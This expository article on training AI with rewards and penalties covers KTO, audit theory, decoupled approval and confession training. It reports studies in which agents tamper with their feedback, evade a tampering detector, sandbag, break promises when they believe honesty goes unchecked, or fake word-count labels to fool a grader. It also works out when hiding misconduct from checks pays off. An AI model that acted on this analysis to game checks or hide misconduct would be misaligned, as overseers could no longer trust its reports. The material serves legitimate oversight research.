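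### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied prospect theory to training language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains on stored answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike direct preference optimisation (DPO), it does not need pairs of answers, and the numbers of good and bad labels can differ.

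Training compares the model with a frozen reference copy. The implied reward of answer y to prompt x is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give it:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference point z₀ is the average of this quantity over the model's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the reference copy. Computing it exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, and replaces a negative result with 0. If training makes an answer more likely regardless of the prompt, the mismatched pairs also become more likely, so the reference point rises and cancels the apparent progress.

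The value of an example and the loss that training minimises are

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,[\lambda_y - v]$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. The weight λ_y is λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones. Lowering the loss raises r for desirable examples and lowers it for undesirable ones. Training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes each update.

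The push on an answer's log-probability has size

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))]$$

KTO's push on an example is strongest when r equals z₀. With β at 0.1, it falls to 42% of its maximum when r is 20 above or below z₀, and to 3% when r is 50 away. A bad answer that has already become rare is therefore pushed down little further, as in negative preference optimisation. The push also weakens when a supposedly bad answer has become much more likely. This protects the model from some false penalties, because such an example may be mislabelled, but it can also prevent the model from learning from a correct label that is hard to fit.

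### Experiments with unbalanced labels

Most of the 2024 experiments split existing preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. KTO matched or beat DPO at every model size tested, from 1 to 30 billion parameters. When the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten bad ones, KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. They compensated for the imbalance by setting λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1.

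In another test they kept only one answer per prompt from a dataset of conversations, which removed 72% of the training data for Mistral-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting KTO model's answers to the dataset's own 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, a gap within the margin of error. Human judges saw a clearer difference when both methods used the full data, preferring KTO's answers to the dataset's 73% of the time and DPO's answers to the dataset's 62% of the time.

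Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO mainly for data that arrives as separate labels, and expect DPO to perform better when preference pairs contain little noise and few contradictions. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO in training reasoning models to be more factual, repeats the original finding that KTO is robust to unbalanced labels but doesn't test it independently. The evidence on imbalance therefore still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

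### How far KTO models loss aversion

KTO keeps two features of prospect theory, the reference point and the declining sensitivity to outcomes far from it. Loss aversion itself is mostly missing. By default both weights are 1, which makes the value curve equally steep on both sides of the reference point. For unequal numbers of examples, the researchers recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le 1.5$$

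where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Good examples then get at least as much total weight as bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. The researchers suggest that bad examples may deserve more weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

They also varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1, for a model trained on equal numbers of good and bad answers. The table lists scores on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

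| Weight on good examples | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The first row is closest to human loss aversion, since bad examples count twice as much as good ones, and it gave by far the worst reasoning score. Equal weights did best on both tests. Zhu and colleagues got good results with rewards one-tenth as strong as penalties, but each of their models learned from its own fresh attempts, where penalties do less damage than on stored text.

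Even unequal weights would not quite be loss aversion, because they depend on an answer's label, not on whether it counts as a gain or a loss. A desirable answer keeps the weight λ_D whether r is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a value function for money is almost certainly wrong for text. The value function describes the person judging the answers, so training a model with KTO does not in itself make the model loss-averse in its own choices.

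### Whether loss aversion makes an agent safer

An agent that weights losses heavily should take fewer harmful gambles, so loss aversion looks like a useful safety feature. Suppose approval gives +1, disapproval gives −1, and the agent multiplies losses by λ. Using the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ from the discussion of random errors, the average values are

$$\text{good action: } (1-\rho^-) - \lambda\rho^-, \qquad \text{bad action: } \rho^+ - \lambda(1-\rho^+)$$

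The values of the two actions differ by (1 + λ)J, so loss aversion never changes which one ranks higher. It matters when the agent has a third option worth 0, such as doing nothing. With equal weights, the agent prefers doing nothing to a bad action as long as the judge wrongly approves fewer than 50% of bad actions. With a λ of 2.25, that threshold rises to 69%, but the agent also prefers doing nothing to a good action once the judge wrongly penalises more than 31% of good actions, instead of 50%.

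This trade is worthwhile if false rewards are common and false penalties are rare, as with many test suites. It is a bad trade for the answer checkers that reject more than 40% of correct science answers. A larger penalty would produce the same caution and the same needless refusals.

Loss aversion strengthens deterrence, but also the motive to avoid detection. In the earlier example, misconduct gained 1 point and carried a penalty of 4, so the penalty deterred it when the chance of detection was above 25%. If the agent weights the penalty 2.25 times as heavily, a chance above about 11% is enough. However, cutting the chance of detection from 50% to 10% is then worth 3.6 points to the agent instead of 1.6.

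An agent with the full prospect-theory value function might be reckless after a mistake. Suppose it can report the mistake and take a certain penalty of 50, or hide it and face an even chance of a penalty of 100. As with the earlier figures for losing $50 and $100, the larger penalty feels less than twice as bad as the smaller one, so the agent hides the mistake. A designer who wants caution would need to leave out this diminishing sensitivity to larger losses.

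### Whether people cheat more to avoid a loss

Some experiments suggest that the threat of a loss makes people more dishonest. In *Cheating and Loss Aversion* (2016), Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan had 600 people solve number puzzles. Some earned money for each success, and others started with money and lost some for each failure. When people reported their own scores without monitoring, those facing losses cheated far more.

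Zeif and Yechiam did not find this effect in seven studies with 3,803 online workers. They raised the starting payment in the loss condition so that the same report always led to the same final payment. The table shows some of their results.

| Task | Expected without cheating | Gain condition | Loss condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported that random numbers averaged above 0.5, for $0.20 | 50% | 60.4% | 64.5% |
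| The same report, for $5 | 50% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Reported number of logic questions solved | 1.9 | 6.05 | 5.98 |
| Gave the search engine's answer to a question despite instructions not to look online | Unknown | 16.0% | 16.5% |

People clearly cheated, but about equally in both conditions. Across the studies, the average difference was 0.004 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.061 to 0.069, so any effect in these settings is probably tiny. More loss-averse people cheated slightly more in both conditions.

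The studies differed from the 2016 experiment in ways that might matter. Grolleau and colleagues handed out cash in advance and assigned whole rooms to one condition, so participants may have influenced their neighbours. Zeif and Yechiam also note that their participants had not earned the money they stood to lose. But in *The effect of loss aversion and entitlement on cheating*, Ortiz, Zindel and Da Silva (2023) had some participants earn the money first and still found no effect of loss aversion. Loss aversion may still affect cheating at much higher stakes. In an earlier experiment that Zeif and Yechiam cite, the threat of a loss increased cheating when €20 was at stake, while the prospect of a gain increased it at €2.

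People may also measure losses from what they expected, whatever the wording of the instructions. *Loss Aversion and Lying Behavior* (2016) predicts that loss-averse people lie more readily to avoid a bad outcome when that outcome was unlikely. If a draw pays $10 or nothing with equal chances, the expected payment is $5, so honestly reporting a bad draw feels like losing $5. If the chance of nothing is only 10%, it feels like losing $9. The paper reports strong support from earlier data and two new experiments. An agent with the same kind of reference point would be most motivated to escape the penalties it least expected, including false penalties for work it had done well.

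## Whether penalties or rewards are safer to rely on

A developer who trusts one signal more than the other can give it more weight or use it alone. The case for relying on penalties has three premises. First, failure is easier to prove than success. For example, one failed test proves that a program has a bug. Second, learners seek out mistaken rewards but find ways around mistaken penalties, so mistaken rewards do more lasting damage. Third, training that only suppresses errors should leave the rest of a model's behaviour largely unchanged.

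Whether failure is easier to certify than success depends on the task. Success is easier to certify with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. If it accepts a proof, the stated theorem is true, but a rejected proof may need only a small repair.

A check can miss many failures even when all its rejections are correct. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model that looked for errors in its own answers flagged only 12.5% of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets half of 100 answers right, and a check with that detection rate never rejects a correct answer. The check penalises about 6 wrong answers and misses 44, so about 47% of the unpenalised answers are wrong. The absence of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026: "the absence of observed failures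 does not establish reliability across settings".

The premise about false rewards fits the experiments with planted errors, but a learner can avoid both true and false penalties by changing whatever the check detects. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D room. The room also contained pairs of blocks, and the distance between them stored the feedback the agent would receive, so the agent could change its own feedback by pushing a block. A standard agent did so in 78% of episodes and collected hardly any apples.

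The researchers then trained a neural network to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty based on its output and ended the episode whenever it put the chance of tampering above 50%. On a standard agent it had not been trained on, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. The agent had learned to spin between two blocks and move each one a little at a time.

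The detector did help when the agent learned from rewards it could not alter. In that setting the penalty cut tampering, most of it presumably accidental, from 6% of episodes to 2%.

Zhu and colleagues found that penalties preserved the variety of a model's answers, but keeping a model near its earlier behaviour is useful only if that behaviour was worth keeping. Suppose a coding agent fixes the bug in 30% of its attempts, edits the failing test in 50% and stores the expected output in 20%. If a penalty eliminates the editing and leaves the other two behaviours in the same proportion, the agent will fix the bug in 60% of attempts but store the output in 40%, twice as often as before. The penalty gave no indication of which remaining behaviour was right. If the agent can end its episodes early, it may also do so to escape further penalties, as the agent in the maze did.

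### The case for rewards

A penalty scheme punishes only misconduct that someone detects, so the agent gains by hiding misconduct. If the agent instead earns a bonus only when a check confirms that it behaved well, it has a reason to keep clear records, write readable code and cooperate with inspections.

The main objection to relying on rewards is that if an agent can make bad work look good, the reward reinforces the forgery. Even an honest judge may reward flattery, because people often approve of what pleases them. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* summarises a study of conversations in which the chatbot Claude might undermine users' agency or distort their view of reality. The researchers found that a preference model trained on user feedback did not consistently penalise such conversations and often rewarded them.

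Verification can also take a lot of effort, because confirming that work is good means looking for every fault that matters. A developer who can do only a few thorough checks will leave most good work without a bonus.

### A bonus and a penalty of the same size

Suppose misconduct gains an agent 1 point and a check happens half the time. Under one scheme, the agent loses 4 points if the check finds misconduct. Under the other, it gains 4 points if the check confirms good conduct. The table shows the average score for each kind of conduct.

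| Situation | Penalty: good conduct | Penalty: misconduct | Bonus: good conduct | Bonus: misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks work as intended | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| The agent can hide from checks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Misconduct passes 75% of checks | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The agent knows no check is coming | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both schemes favour good conduct by 1 point when the checks work. If the agent can act unseen, the penalty scheme fails, because misconduct is worth 1 and good conduct 0. The bonus scheme still works, because an agent that hides its misconduct keeps the 1 point but gives up a bonus worth 2 on average.

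If misconduct passes as good conduct in a fraction m of the checks, it is worth 1 + 2m points under the bonus scheme, where good conduct is worth 2, and −1 + 2m under the penalty scheme, where good conduct is worth 0. Misconduct therefore scores higher than good conduct under both schemes when m is above one half. The bonus scheme has an additional weakness if the agent can invent a record of a check that never happened. Such a record earns 4 points even for a well-behaved agent, which would gain nothing from it under the penalty scheme.

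The bonus scheme also fails if the agent knows in advance that no check is coming. Good conduct then cannot earn the bonus, so misconduct is worth 1 point more, as it was when the supervisor was absent. The bonus also discourages misconduct only in the work it covers. An agent might do its assigned task well but misuse its access to another system that nobody inspects. It would then collect both the average bonus of 2 points and the 1 point from misconduct.

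As with the blocked verdicts discussed earlier, the difference comes from how each scheme scores a missing verdict, not from whether the scores are positive or negative. Subtracting 4 from every score turns the bonus scheme into a penalty scheme that scores unverified conduct as a failure and protects equally well against hiding.

Group-relative training shows the same symmetry. Suppose four of eight attempts are good and the other four are misconduct, and checks cover two of each. The advantages are as follows.

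| Scheme | Good, checked | Good, unchecked | Misconduct, checked | Misconduct, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1.67 | +1.00 |
| Bonus | +1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Good attempts average +0.33 and misconduct averages −0.33 under both schemes. But the penalty scheme reinforces unchecked misconduct, while the bonus scheme discourages unchecked good conduct. If the prompt reveals that there will be no check, all eight attempts go unchecked, and each good attempt gets −1 and each case of misconduct gets +1 under either scheme.

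### Audits that reward the truth

In the 1980s, economists studying taxation also concluded that an audit should sometimes bring a reward. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) considers an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it can verify only through a costly audit. In the most efficient schemes, wealthier people pay more in advance and are less likely to be audited. These schemes generally involve random audits and rebates after an audit.

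Caltech's 1986 magazine article *The Tax Compliance* explains the result. Auditors fine people who lied about their income and give rebates to people who told the truth, so that honest taxpayers would want an audit. Border did not expect this to become law. Giving rebates to only some honest people, chosen by chance, might seem unfair, and he doubted that lawmakers would pay citizens to do what they should do anyway.

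In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) reach a similar conclusion for taxes that redistribute income. They show that in very general circumstances the tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove truthful. The same analysis applies to insurance claims.

An authority could also reward reports that it has not audited, but Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) explain in *Tight Samurai Accountant* that this encourages other people to lie by imitating those reports. A refund after an audit goes only to people who told the truth. The authority should therefore raise the refund for audited reports to its maximum before it refunds anything for unaudited ones. Likewise, if the developer in the earlier example also gave the 4-point bonus when there was no check, hiding would again be advantageous, and the scheme would be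 equivalent to the penalty scheme.

A very large reward might seem to make audits almost unnecessary, since even a tiny chance of receiving it could keep people honest. Snyder (1999), in *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, proved that this does not work for a lender whose borrower can repay only out of the money a project earns. If the borrower reports earnings of x, the chance of an audit must be at least

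$$\frac{K - x}{\bar X}$$

where K is the amount of the loan and X̄ is the project's average earnings. For a loan of 40 and earnings spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average is 50. The lender must then audit at least 80% of reports of 0 and at least 40% of reports of 20. If audits of low reports were rare, every borrower could claim to have earned almost nothing, and the lender would not recover the loan.

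Snyder's limit does not apply directly to training, because a reward is a number that a developer can increase without spending anything. But group-relative training limits the effect of a large bonus, just as it limits the effect of a large penalty. If a check covers 1% of attempts and four of the eight attempts in a group are good, about 96% of groups contain no checked good attempt. In those groups, training reinforces misconduct however large the bonus is.

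Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied people who report their own violations, such as firms that disclose pollutant spills. In their scheme, a person who confesses receives the average penalty with certainty. In the earlier example, that person loses 2 points instead of facing an even chance of losing 4. Misconduct is still worth −1 on average, so deterrence is unchanged, and setting the penalty slightly below 2 makes confession the better choice. The authority saves money because it does not need to investigate anyone who confesses. If 20 of 100 people break the rule and all confess, checking half of the others takes 40 investigations instead of 50.

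This scheme still depends on the threat of detection, since violators who can hide have no reason to pay 2 points for confessing.

### How trained models differ from taxpayers

In Border and Sobel's model, the authority commits to an audit policy in advance, an audit always reveals the truth, and taxpayers are indifferent between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average. Caltech's article calls these assumptions unrealistic even for taxes. They may fit AI training worse, because a verifier can make mistakes, a capable agent might interfere with the audit, and a model usually has to infer the chance of a check from experience.

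Training also changes the agent itself, whereas an audit does not change a taxpayer's preferences. A model that has learned to behave well out of habit may keep doing so even when nobody checks, but if it has learned to do whatever it thinks earns reward, its behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found signs of such dependence in models from the same line as OpenAI's o3. The researchers taught some copies of a model that the grader rewarded completing the task while leadership demanded honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. A copy from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the opposite. It was also more sensitive to these beliefs than a copy from earlier in training. The researchers saw the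 same pattern in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

Audit theory fits such a model fairly well, since the model responds to the incentives it believes it faces. But it could stop being honest if it concluded that nobody was grading honesty.

### Decoupled approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can change the feedback on that same action. Uesato and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to update the policy only for the action the agent asked about.

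Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for working and 0 for tampering, but each tampering action adds 10 points to the next feedback the agent receives. The agent tampers in half of its steps.

| Action being judged | Average feedback, ordinary training | Average feedback, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

Under ordinary training, only the tampering action gets the extra 10 points. Under decoupled approval, the agent chooses which action to take independently of which action to ask about, so both actions get an extra 5 points on average and working keeps its 1-point lead.

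If k is the action the agent asks about, δ(k) is the supervisor's true verdict and c is the amount that tampering adds, then the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others by the same total amount. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update for the same reason that a baseline does.

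The table shows how often agents tampered in the apple-collecting task and how well they did by the designers' measure.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

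Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, before any decoupling. The supervisor considers an action's later consequences when giving approval, so the agent needs to consider only the next approval signal and has no reason to set up future opportunities to tamper. Without decoupling, it still tampered when it came across a block on its way to an apple. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could not alter its rewards, without requiring the supervisor to recognise tampering.

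Uesato and colleagues think their main assumption is too strong for many real settings. The proof requires tampering to change the verdicts on all actions by the same amount. But an agent could convince its supervisor that one particular action is excellent, which would raise only that action's score. The supervisor must also predict the effects of actions that nobody has carried out. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards stood in for the supervisor, and each agent took about 100 million steps, far too many for a person to judge.

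### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to separate rewards, in which a language model receives one reward for its answer and another for reporting honestly on that answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model then scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

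Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, this one does not deter misconduct. If misconduct gains 1 point and an honest report earns 2, a model that cheats and confesses gets 3 points, while one that behaves well and says so gets 2. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. They are useful because they let developers find problems they would otherwise miss.

A model could also try to deceive the reward model that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake one, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as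 the grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because a model that faked a result can show exactly how it did so.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved 40% of the time, it would have failed to confess 11% of its misconduct. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion about the instructions or the answer.

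In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to label sentences "(12)" or "(18)" whatever their real length, and the grader often accepted the labels. During training, the grader became less accurate on non-compliant answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its failures. This supports the argument that honesty is easier, although a word count is easy to check once somebody has pointed out the problem.

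Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little. When it had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often stated that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, and less often expressed uncertainty. These confessions are more useful, but the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

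Results worsened on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. They also warn that a confession may cover only the questions that developers thought to ask. A monitor often did worse when they gave it confessions instead of the model's reasoning.

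In a small reproduction with Qwen3-8B, confessions also became more honest during training. They stayed honest under prompts that pressured the model to appear successful, but not under a prompt that ordered it to claim full compliance. The evidence is limited because the task instructions included writing a word count after each sentence, so the model did not have to discover the trick.

Penalising what a model confesses would have the same drawback as penalising its written reasoning. According to ML Safety Newsletter, such training could favour dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones. A penalty based on self-reports can also fall on honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating by a coding model, one based on the model's self-reports and the other on a detector trained on its behaviour. The self-report penalty reduced the reward for honest, successful solutions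 by an average of 0.6 points, while the detector penalty barely reduced it.

After longer training, both methods held cheating to about 1% of attempts on new problems. Honest successes made up 16.8% of attempts under the self-report penalty and 21.5% under the detector, although with seven pairs of runs this difference could be due to chance. By then, the self-report penalty on honest solutions had risen to an average of 0.75 points.

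Even when the rewards are separate, confession training changes the same parameters that produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two more fully by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The developer switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter cannot affect that answer. The main model's training can still affect the reporter, because the reporter relies on the main model's parameters. If ordinary training has taught the main model to conceal its shortcuts, the adapter has to overcome that habit.
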